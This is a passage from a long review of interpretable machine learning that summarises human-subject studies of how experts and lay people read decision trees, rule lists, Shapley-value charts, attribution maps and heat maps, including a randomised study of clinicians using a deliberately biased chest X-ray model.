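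In the second task, participants had to give the new answer after one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks in which to redo it, so they had to reason about the change. Half of the correct answers were yes, and half of the changes reversed the answer. Guessing would therefore score 50% on either task, as would assuming in the second that the change made no difference.

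| Correct, out of 930 people | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People did better than guessing on both tasks with the decision tree and with logistic regression. With the neural network, they did better than guessing only when running the model, since their 54% accuracy on the changed input could easily be chance. The researchers did not compare the rate of getting both tasks right with the 25% expected from guessing.

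Participants did better with the decision tree than with logistic regression or the neural network. They also did better with logistic regression than with the network on the changed input, but the difference was not clear when they ran the model, perhaps because the worksheets were so similar.

The 54% may understate how well people followed the network. Someone who got the first answer wrong, and then correctly judged that the change made no difference, would repeat the wrong answer and fail both tasks. Based on the published totals, 59% of participants correctly judged whether the network's answer would change, counting the 337 who got both answers right and the 212 who got both wrong. The figure was 65% for logistic regression and 73% for the tree. The order of the models stays the same, but 59% of 930 people is clearly better than guessing.

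### Counting the operations

To compare effort across models, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. Every question in a decision tree takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. Reaching the answer takes two more, so

operations = 3 × number of questions + 2

In the paper's example, a decision tree performs 17 operations over 5 questions for one input and 32 operations over 10 questions for another. A logistic regression or neural network performs the same number of operations for every input.

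People took longer as the number of operations rose, most clearly when running the model. Some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network, and the researchers suspect these participants kept going because they feared losing their pay. Accuracy fell as operations increased for decision trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two models.

Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that needs more than 100 operations. But none of the trees or regressions needed that many, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a network's size from that of its form.

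The operation count also poorly predicts how long an expert review would take, because it measures the work of making one prediction. A reviewer has to read the whole model, and a full tree ten questions deep needs only 32 operations per patient but has 1,024 rules.

The participants could not apply subject knowledge because the inputs were letters and the data were artificial. Every model was perfectly accurate on its test data, so there were no faulty patterns to catch. Someone could run a pneumonia model flawlessly and still miss that asthma lowers the predicted risk, which a doctor could notice without running the model. Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as a lower bound, meaning that a model people can't run or reason about in this way should not count as interpretable.

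Decision trees do not always work best, even for lay people. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks on two real datasets and explained each network with a small decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of the two. Their 340 online participants predicted the networks' answers, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes without it.

On the mushroom data, people who could see the decision tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. On the wine data, people working without the explanation in view did better if they had learned the weights (72.3%) than if they had learned the tree (63.9%). When people in the wine group tried to reverse a network's answer by changing one input, those who had used the weights succeeded only 43.6% of the time, and those who had used the tree succeeded 26.8% of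 the time.

Rawshan and colleagues think the tree suited the mushroom data because those data contain fewer linear relationships. The tree for the mushroom data was also slightly smaller. Another 300 recruits failed the comprehension questions and took no further part, so the results come from the people who found the explanations easiest to follow.

### Clinicians rating phrases from two models

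In *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018), experts judged what the models had learned. Phenotyping here means working out from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient has a condition such as depression or advanced heart disease. For ten conditions, the researchers compared a neural network that read the text itself with a random forest whose inputs were medical concepts that a program had found in the text and clinicians had judged relevant to the condition.

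For each condition, the researchers took the five most influential phrases from the network and the five most influential concepts from the forest. Clinicians rated these 100 items from 0 (unrelated to the condition) to 3 (a direct indicator). They saw only the item and the name of the condition, and did not know which model the item came from. Across 300 ratings, the network's phrases averaged 2.44 and the forest's concepts 1.90, a statistically significant difference.

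This result is surprising if one expects a model to make more sense to clinicians when clinicians chose its inputs. For alcohol abuse, the forest ranked "victim of abuse" above "alcohol abuse", while the network picked out phrases such as "EtOH abuse" (EtOH is a common abbreviation for alcohol). The clinicians called the network's phrases specific and the forest's concepts generic.

The wording may account for part of the difference, because a phrase taken from a patient's notes gives more context than a dictionary term, regardless of what the two models have learned. The raters had also helped to label the summaries used for training, so they were partly judging whether the models had recovered the raters' own definitions.

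Five phrases per condition are a small part of what the network responds to. The paper prints a longer list for advanced heart disease, which includes "respiratory viral infection by DFA" and "bifurcation aneurysm clipping". Neither describes heart disease, and someone reviewing only the top five phrases might not see them.

Gehrmann and colleagues do not report how long the ratings took. 300 ratings would take an hour and 40 minutes at the 20 seconds per rule that clinicians in San Francisco needed. Labelling the 1,610 summaries took clinicians more than 500 hours.

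### Trees against rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the reader takes in order, stopping at the first one that applies. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) compared a rule list with a decision tree. They trained both to imitate a random forest that predicted who was at high risk of diabetes. The tree had 31 nodes, counting both questions and answers, and was much larger than the list.

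The researchers wanted to help data scientists check models, so they recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered five questions about each format and did significantly better with the tree. On the question about which parts of the model mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. The fourth rule in a list applies only to patients the first three missed, so readers have to keep those exceptions in mind.

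The researchers also showed the tree to a physician, who helped to explain a fault. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the model rated those with a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection as having a low risk of diabetes. The physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, and suggested that the patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on reducing their risk. The data were consistent with this explanation, since patients in that group with no previous doctor's visit had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one visit. Anyone who used the model to decide who needs preventive care might therefore withdraw that care from the patients it was helping.

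The tree format made this pattern visible. None of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most influential inputs. Abdominal pain had almost no correlation with high risk across all patients (0.008), but a negative correlation (−0.098) among those over 50 with high cholesterol. An additive model with only single-input curves would probably have shown a nearly flat line for abdominal pain, giving a doctor no reason to question it.

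A tree that imitates another model can also change from one extraction to the next. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the forest and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the nodes matched when the method drew 2,000 artificial patients to choose each question, and 67% matched when it drew 20,000. A physician might therefore see different rules if the tree were extracted again, so it matters that the researchers confirmed the diabetes pattern in both the forest and the data.

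*Interpretable Machine Learning Classifiers for Brain Tumour Survival Prediction* (Charlton, Poon and colleagues, 2021) used rule lists to predict whether a patient would survive for more than a year after diagnosis. Two of the paper's clinician co-authors, who had no part in building the models, gave what the paper calls relatively informal feedback on several lists. They found the rules informative and consistent with medical knowledge. The paper does not report how long the review took, any measure of agreement, or any rule that they rejected.

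One of the lists has a clear fault, though, because it can give an older patient a much higher chance of survival than a younger one with the same findings. Two patients aged 70 and 80 could both have a malignant glioma, another illness and near-normal daily functioning, with a biopsy as their first treatment and no shift of the brain's midline on their scans. The fifth rule covers patients aged 68 to 74 with another illness and gives the 70-year-old an 8.7% chance of surviving the year. The 80-year-old is too old for that rule and goes on to the tenth, which covers anyone left who has no midline shift and gives an 84.1% chance.

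The published feedback does not mention this. Both rules look reasonable separately, and the 84.1% may be accurate for the whole group that reaches the tenth rule. The problem appears only when a reader follows two similar patients down the list, the kind of reasoning the graduate students found difficult. Clinicians reviewing a rule list should therefore read each rule and also try the list on pairs of example patients.

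### Has anyone timed experts on several kinds of model?

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* comes closest to this comparison. Ten clinicians judged whether patients with COVID-19 needed hospital care. For each patient, they saw a prediction from a Bayesian network, a readable model that uses a diagram of probabilities to show how the inputs and outcome depend on one another. They also saw a prediction from a boosted ensemble of trees, with two post hoc explanations: a chart of how much each input contributed and a small decision tree built around that patient.

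Two of the clinicians thought aloud while the researchers timed them. For each patient's prediction, both spent an average of 17 seconds on the contribution chart, 20 to 30 seconds on the Bayesian network and more than 30 seconds on the small tree. Reviewing a whole model was not timed. Talking may have slowed the clinicians down. They often skipped the Bayesian network because they found it hard to understand, so a short time does not always mean that an explanation was easy to read.

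The ten clinicians agreed with the predictions 86% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Since nobody recorded what the clinicians would have decided without help, the study can't show how much the explanations contributed to their agreement.

In a larger study, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), Brown, Oguss and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians about three kinds of explanation, but all three described the same neural network. Participants took an average of 48 minutes to work through five patient cases and the questionnaires. The study measured how far the explanations increased clinicians' trust and sense of understanding, and whether they changed which inputs clinicians considered important. It did not test whether clinicians had understood correctly or could find faults. *Which explainable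 AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which clinicians' comprehension often differed from their own assessment of it.

No published study appears to have timed experts reviewing whole models from different families. The times for curves and rules in earlier reviews came from different people answering different questions, so they cannot show which kind of model is quicker to check. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* holds that interpretability is not directly comparable across such different models and uses measures such as tree size instead.

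Researchers could plant a fault in a set of records, train a tree, an additive model and a neural network on those records, and randomly assign each doctor to review one of the models. The time each doctor took and the share who found the fault would be better measures of how easily doctors can corroborate a model than the number of operations.

### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

On tabular data (records in rows and columns), the best readable models are often nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. *GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared five kinds of additive model with six standard methods on 12 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the best additive model's F1 score was never more than 0.012 below that of the best standard method.

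Zschech and colleagues also describe the results for predicting quantities as very close, but that depends on whether the difference is expressed in absolute or relative terms. The largest gap was in data on bicycle use, where the best additive model had a typical error of 0.060 and the best standard method 0.041. The absolute difference was 0.019, which made the additive model's error almost 50% higher.

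The choice between readable models can also affect accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were the most accurate at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently the most accurate. Most of the medical models in these reviews predict yes-or-no outcomes, so their developers have good reason to try several readable forms and consider the experts' needs when choosing between them.

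The simplest models can lose much more accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores for logistic regression, a decision tree and three black-box methods on seven datasets. The better of the two simple models scored within 0.05 of the best black box on five datasets but fell 0.10 and 0.19 short on the other two. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), a single tree explained 28% of the variation in household income, while an ensemble of 500 trees explained 55%. Checking the ensemble's 32,000 rules at 20 seconds each would take one reviewer about 178 hours.

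According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models do worst when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, but they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small. Text is harder for readable models. In the phenotyping study, the neural network's F1 score averaged 76.5 out of 100 over the ten conditions, compared with 67.2 for the forest that used concepts clinicians had chosen.

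The brain-tumour results show that the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model also depends on which models count as readable. The better of the two rule lists was right for 78.2% of patients, logistic regression for 80.5%, and the best black-box model, a support vector machine, for 80.9%. Charlton and colleagues group logistic regression with the black boxes, but a clinician can read its weights. The regression had 94 inputs, whereas the printed example of the better rule list has six lines, so the main benefit of accepting the rule list's lower accuracy is a shorter review.

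Comparing models across separate studies is much less informative than comparing them on the same tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity*, a 2026 review of work on a muscle disorder, found accuracies of 74% to 96% for readable models and 87% to 95% for black boxes. The studies differed in their patients and methods, so the overlap is weak evidence of how much accuracy a developer would lose by switching from a black box to a readable model.

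Sometimes a model can be made easier to read with almost no loss of accuracy. Equally accurate additive models can have different curves, so *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) examines which version would best serve a particular user. The clearest version may not be the right one.

Some of a flexible model's extra accuracy may be worthless in practice, because it may pick up more accidental patterns like the one about asthma than a readable model does. Developers who want to know how much accuracy they would lose with a readable model should therefore compare the models on records from another period or another hospital.

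## Shapley-value charts shown to clinicians, fraud analysts and claims assessors

When a model is too complex for people to read, such as a large ensemble of decision trees, developers often give experts a chart of how much each input contributed to one prediction. Most of these charts use Shapley values, which are calculated with a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members.

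### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

The calculation starts from the model's average output and adds the case's inputs one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output. These changes depend on the order in which the inputs are added, so the method averages them over all possible orders.

Suppose a model scores purchases for fraud from 0 to 100 using two inputs: the amount, and whether the delivery address differs from the cardholder's. For one purchase, with invented numbers, it gives these scores:

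| Inputs known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Amount only | 20 |
| Address only | 30 |
| Both | 70 |

There are two orders in which to add the inputs.

| Order | Amount adds | Address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Amount first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Address first | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 35 |

The two values add up to 60, which is exactly the gap between the average score of 10 and this purchase's score of 70. For any number of inputs d, the Shapley value of input i is

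φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always one half.

In the example, the amount adds 10 points by itself and the address adds 20, so the other 30 points come from the combination. The Shapley values split those 30 points equally between the two features. A model that independently added 25 points for the amount and 35 for the address would produce the same chart, so an analyst could not tell from the chart that the combination matters.

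Calculating Shapley values exactly becomes impractical as inputs are added, because a model with 54 inputs has about 18 quadrillion subsets of inputs. Software therefore samples the subsets or uses shortcuts that work only for certain models, such as TreeSHAP for tree-based models.

### The background and correlated inputs

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so Shapley-value software fills the gaps with background values, usually taken from a sample of other records. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of doing this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, and the choice of method can change a chart completely.

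Suppose a fraud score rises by one point for every €10 spent, and a customer spends €500. With the same model and purchase, the bar for the amount spent is +45 if the background is all customers, who spend €50 on average, and −10 if it is business customers, who spend €600 on average.

Correlated inputs cause problems for Shapley values, as they do for risk curves. In the earlier example, two kidney tests always rise and fall together. Suppose the model uses only the first, adding 0.6 to the log-odds of death for each unit, and the patient is one unit above average on both. A marginal background fills in unknown inputs with values from any patient. A conditional background uses only patients who match this one on the inputs already known, so knowing the second test result also determines the first.

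| Inputs known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First test only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second test only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Bar for first test** | **0.6** | **0.3** |
| **Bar for second test** | **0** | **0.3** |

A doctor looking at the conditional chart might criticise the model for relying on a test that the model ignores. The marginal chart avoids this problem, but calculating it involves running the model on patients who could not exist, with a high result on one test and a low result on the other.

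### One case or many

To summarise many cases, developers usually average the size of each input's Shapley values and ignore the signs:

importance of input j = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ|, summing over n cases

In a bar chart of average absolute Shapley values, an input that adds 2 points for half of all patients and subtracts 2 for the rest gets the same bar as one that always adds 2. On the pneumonia records, such a chart could show that asthma matters without showing that it lowers the predicted risk. Some summaries plot a dot for every case, which shows the direction but not how inputs combine.

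A Shapley-value chart for one case shows whether each input raised or lowered the prediction, but only for that case. In an additive model with no interaction terms, an input's marginal Shapley value is the height of its risk curve at the patient's value, provided the curve averages zero over the background data. The chart therefore shows one point from each curve. If inputs interact, two patients of the same age can have different bars for age, and readers may not be able to work out the model's rule even from many charts.

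### Ten clinicians rate four formats

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten cardiologists and internal medicine doctors evaluated explanations of a heart-disease model. In 30-minute sessions, each doctor reviewed three patient cases with four kinds of explanation and rated each kind from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

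| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Shapley summary over many patients | 4.5 |
| Statement of what would change the prediction | 4.2 |
| LIME chart for one patient | 3.1 |
| Shapley chart for one patient | Not reported |

LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for slightly altered versions of a case and shows the simple model's weights. Agreement in Münster, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71.

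That is far above the 0.01 in Münster, but the Münster doctors judged whether a model's patterns should stay in it. These doctors said which formats they found useful, and they could agree on that even if they all misread the charts. The pilot did not test whether they understood the explanations, made better decisions or noticed faults. The best-rated format also gave the least information about the patient being reviewed.

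The reported alpha is hard to reproduce. If the ratings are treated as ordinary numbers, the published means and standard deviations give an alpha of about 0.45 for the three reported formats. The missing ratings might explain the difference, but only if the doctors rated the single-patient Shapley chart very differently from the other formats.

One doctor liked being able to tell patients what to change. The doctors were given an example in which lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce risk by 15%. That figure is the change in the model's output when somebody edits the cholesterol input, which may differ from the change in a patient's risk when their cholesterol falls. The pneumonia model, for example, predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but developing asthma would not make a patient safer.

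### An audit with 3,735 case reviews

In an April 2026 audit, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured participants' decisions as well as their opinions. The 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. Only five were professional fraud analysts, and for every dataset, fewer than four in ten participants said they knew the subject. The results therefore apply more to people with some technical training than to domain experts.

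For each case, participants saw the model's score and the case's data. Except in a comparison condition, they also saw a chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and marked each explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers varied the background but kept the layout the same.

None of the eight kinds of Shapley chart clearly changed accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision with a chart ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without one. These estimates are imprecise, so the charts could still have modestly improved or reduced accuracy.

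Three kinds of chart clearly made people more confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating rose by a factor of 1.58 with conditional charts, 1.55 with charts that filled gaps from a similar case with a different prediction, and 1.49 with charts that used each input's average.

To draw charts quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each kind of Shapley value. The approximations were least accurate for conditional charts and charts based on a similar case, where they matched a slower, more exact calculation on the most important input in only 63% and 53% of cases, respectively. People became more confident after seeing these charts, even though the charts often put the wrong input first by their own definition of importance.

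Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether standard technical scores predicted people's reactions. No score, including a faithfulness test that removes the top-ranked inputs first, had a positive association with clarity or confidence. The kind of explanation that concentrated most on a few inputs was among those people found confusing, although developers often assume that such explanations are easier to use.

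Technical scores are still worth using, because a faithful explanation of a strange model may well be confusing. The audit cannot show whether higher scores predict better decisions, because no kind of chart led to better decisions.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two experiments had professional fraud analysts do something close to their normal work. An online retailer's model automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts decide the uncertain cases. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three analysts review such purchases with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score, and then with the score and an explanation. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment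 with the same three analysts and purchases they had not seen.

Each explanation listed six inputs and came from TreeSHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter credits each input with the changes it causes in the prediction along the paths through the trees. The second experiment added two placebos, one listing randomly chosen inputs and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

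| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Time without penalty, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
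| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

In 2022 the analysts could also refer a purchase to a senior colleague, and the researchers added 600 seconds for each referral. The last column removes that penalty, using the published referral rate. Most of the 28 seconds saved by the model's score came from fewer referrals, and only about 6 came from faster decisions. Adding TreeSHAP then increased the analysts' own time by about 10 seconds.

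The analysts did not perform better with real explanations than with placebos, although they rated the information as much poorer when the inputs were random or irrelevant. With LIME, they said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they had only the score, but they were no more accurate.

Interviews suggest that the extra time went into checking the explanations. One analyst checked each explanation against the transaction data, while another stopped using explanations that did not make sense and worked faster as a result.

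### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

Jesus and colleagues concluded that the model's score made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the score helped and the explanations only added time. The two studies conflict less than these conclusions suggest. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the accuracy gain from explanations in Jesus and colleagues' 2021 study as statistically significant, but the 2021 paper reports that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The drop in accuracy caused by the score had a p-value of 0.08, so it would also have failed the usual 5% threshold.

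The main change in design was the share of fraudulent purchases, which fell from half in the 2021 study to 15% in the 2022 study, the real rate for these uncertain cases. Analysts approve most purchases, so their accuracy is higher when fraud is rare. If the 2021 analysts had caught the same share of frauds and rejected the same share of honest purchases at a 15% fraud rate, their accuracy with transaction data alone would have been about 77%, almost exactly the 2022 figure.

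The same adjustment gives 72% with the score, so it does not explain why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. The difference may be due to chance, because the first experiment had only 200 purchases in each of these conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that an unrealistically high fraud rate may also have confused analysts who expected fraud to be rare.

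Approving every purchase unread would have been right about 85% of the time in 2022, more often than the analysts were in any condition, so the second experiment also measured lost revenue. Its formula charges three times the purchase price for a missed fraud and 0.8 times the price for rejecting an honest customer:

regret = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of honest purchases rejected) / (4 × value of all honest purchases)

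The 4 in the denominator is the value of each honest purchase plus three times that value for the customer's future spending. Regret was 9.5% with transaction data, 8.9% with the score and 9.7% with TreeSHAP, but the differences were not statistically significant. The score had raised accuracy mainly by helping analysts reject fewer honest purchases, which is the cheaper mistake.

The explanations may even have made analysts worse at catching fraud. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with a real explanation, but each condition had about 75 frauds, so the difference could be chance.

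Both experiments depended on three analysts, who all went through the stages in the same order. In the 2022 experiment, they saw TreeSHAP explanations first and placebos last, so they may have become quicker at ignoring explanations by the time they reached the placebos. The analysts also received no feedback, and might learn to use the charts better over several months.

### Claims assessors preferred text

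At BMW, assessors decide how much the company should contribute to repairs its warranty does not cover. A model recommends a share of the cost, from 0% to 100%. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) asked the people who work with these claims how the model's recommendations should be explained.

In a first survey, 36 assessors, managers, business specialists and IT staff rated several kinds of explanation. They favoured lists of the inputs that mattered most in a single case, although the median answer for every kind was at least "agree" that it was useful. The researchers suspect that many participants did not fully understand the differences between the kinds.

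A second survey showed 23 people, 11 of them assessors, four ways to present Shapley values. Two were charts, one was a plain list, and the fourth was a text that contrasted the reasons for paying with the reasons for paying less and compared the recommendation with the amount requested. The text was the most popular, with about 64% of the assessors' votes and half of all votes.

Participants generally agreed that the explanation increased their trust, would help them finish faster and would lead them to follow the recommendation. Nobody measured their speed or their decisions, and the fraud analysts had slowed down when they received explanations. Checking the decisions would be difficult because a goodwill payment has no correct amount. The model learned from assessors' past choices, so it may have learned their mistakes too. Haas and colleagues warn that more trust could lead people to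 rely on the system too much.

The researchers tested whether the explanations were stable by making small changes to 100 claims, such as adding 100 to the mileage or one month to the car's age. The recommendation changed in at most 1% of claims, but the five most important inputs or their order changed in about half. The top two hardly ever changed. An assessor comparing two nearly identical claims could therefore see different reasons for the same payment, especially further down the list.

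### Attribution maps for network traffic

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that network specialists should check what traffic classifiers have learned. These models identify which application, such as Skype or Netflix, sent a packet. An attribution map colours each byte of the packet by its contribution to the prediction. The maps do not use Shapley values, but as with a Shapley chart, the specialist must decide whether the highlighted inputs make sense.

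Port numbers, which help computers direct traffic, are a shortcut in the test data. In an average application's traffic, 87% of the combinations of ports and protocol occur in no other application. This is partly due to how the data were recorded, so a model that relies on ports could fail on another network.

A neural network reached 93.6% accuracy when the researchers hid only the internet addresses. When they also hid the ports and the numbers that keep packets in order, accuracy fell to 50.2%. A simpler model that saw only the ports and one of those numbers scored 93.3%. After retraining without any of this information, the neural network reached 91.1%, although it may have relied on other quirks of how the data was recorded.

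The masking tests exposed this dependence without a specialist, but a specialist still has to judge whether it is reasonable. Cherepanov and colleagues describe a hypothetical specialist who decides that using a port to recognise Spotify reflects the dataset. They draw on earlier interviews and discussions with practitioners, but report no number of analysts, review times or agreement for their framework.

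The developers also combine the maps of many packets into one for each application, because practitioners often want to know a model's overall strategy. This makes it possible to review a dataset of about 10 million packets from 15 applications. The result depends on how the developers average the maps, and averaging could hide a shortcut that affects only a few packets.

### Approving a pattern once or checking every case

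Experts can approve a risk curve once and only need to check it again if developers retrain the model, but every decision comes with a new case-level chart.

The second Münster review took nine person-minutes per function. At that pace, approving a model with 68 functions would take about 10 person-hours. TreeSHAP charts added about 10 seconds to each fraud analyst's decision, which would add up to the same amount of time after roughly 3,700 purchases. One set of BMW records included 339,391 claims that needed a manual decision, and an extra 10 seconds on each would add up to more than 940 hours.

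Reading a chart for every case can still be worthwhile if it reveals a mistake in that person's data, which approving a curve in advance cannot do. But it is an incomplete check on the model, because a chart usually shows only four to six inputs. Across all the purchases that Jesus and colleagues explained with LIME, the charts named only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, so an analyst who read every chart would have learned nothing about the other 77. The TreeSHAP charts named 89.

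Experts could instead read a sample of charts before anyone uses the model. If a faulty pattern affects 2% of cases, a reviewer who reads 50 random charts has a 36% chance of missing it entirely. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer would need to read 149 charts, which would take about two hours at the fraud analysts' pace with TreeSHAP. The reviewer would also have to recognise the fault, which might appear as a single small bar.

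## Clinicians shown heat maps from a deliberately biased model

Unlike the placebo tests, which gave fraud analysts fake explanations of a genuine model, a randomised study published in JAMA in December 2023 tested real explanations of a biased one. A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan deliberately biased a model that diagnoses patients partly from chest X-rays, then tested whether heat maps exposing the bias would stop clinicians from following the model. US Food and Drug Administration guidance had highlighted the value of such explanations, according to Healthcare Dive.

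### How a heat map marks part of an X-ray

The study used Grad-CAM, a common way to make heat maps for networks that process images. These networks slide small filters over the picture and produce a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM first works out how much each grid matters to the score for a diagnosis:

weight of a grid = average, over all positions, of how fast the score rises as the grid's value there rises

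It then adds the weighted grids together and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat at a position = max(0, Σ weight × grid value at that position)

Suppose there are two grids with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, again with invented numbers.

| Position | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower right lung | 4 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Collarbone | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

The software stretches the result over the X-ray and colours it, so the lung would look brighter than the collarbone. Because the calculation adds the grids together, the map does not show which pattern the network found in either place.

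### Three planted biases

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each was asked to assess nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous breathing problem, using the patients' symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were to be a cause.

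The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI. For the next six, they also saw the model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease, and a random half of them saw heat maps too. The model was biased for three of these six patients. For the last patient, the clinicians got advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The study's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes the three biases:

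| Disease | The biased model always gave a high score to |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Patients aged 80 or over |
| Heart failure | Patients with a body mass index of 30 or more |
| COPD | X-rays altered by an image filter |

Each clinician saw only one of the biases, and the model's scores for the other two diseases were standard. A heat map appeared whenever a score was above 50. For the age bias, the maps highlighted features such as low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For the weight bias, they highlighted body fat, study co-author Michael Sjoding said in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the maps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was wrong.

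### Accuracy fell with or without the maps

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

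The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Most of the drop came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. A model that always gives a high score to people over 80 would push them towards that mistake.

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2), with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may therefore have slightly lowered accuracy, left it unchanged, or raised it by as much as 7 points, which would be more than half of the accuracy lost to the bias. The study is too imprecise to show that heat maps are useless against a biased model.

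The heat maps were not enough to bring clinicians back to baseline. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians who saw the biased model with maps were still 4.9 points below it. If the true benefit of the maps is 2.3 points, a similar study would need about 4,300 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The maps also added 1.5 points with the standard model, although that difference could easily be chance too. If clinicians had used the maps to catch the bias, the maps should have helped much more with the biased model than with the standard one.

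### Why didn't clinicians notice?

Healthcare Dive reports several possible reasons from the paper: many clinicians did not know that models could be biased, they may have needed more training with the maps, and images may be a poor way to describe what a model is doing.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and that only 31.6% had used decision-support tools before. These figures make ignorance a plausible cause, but they do not show that the third who did know about such bias performed any better.

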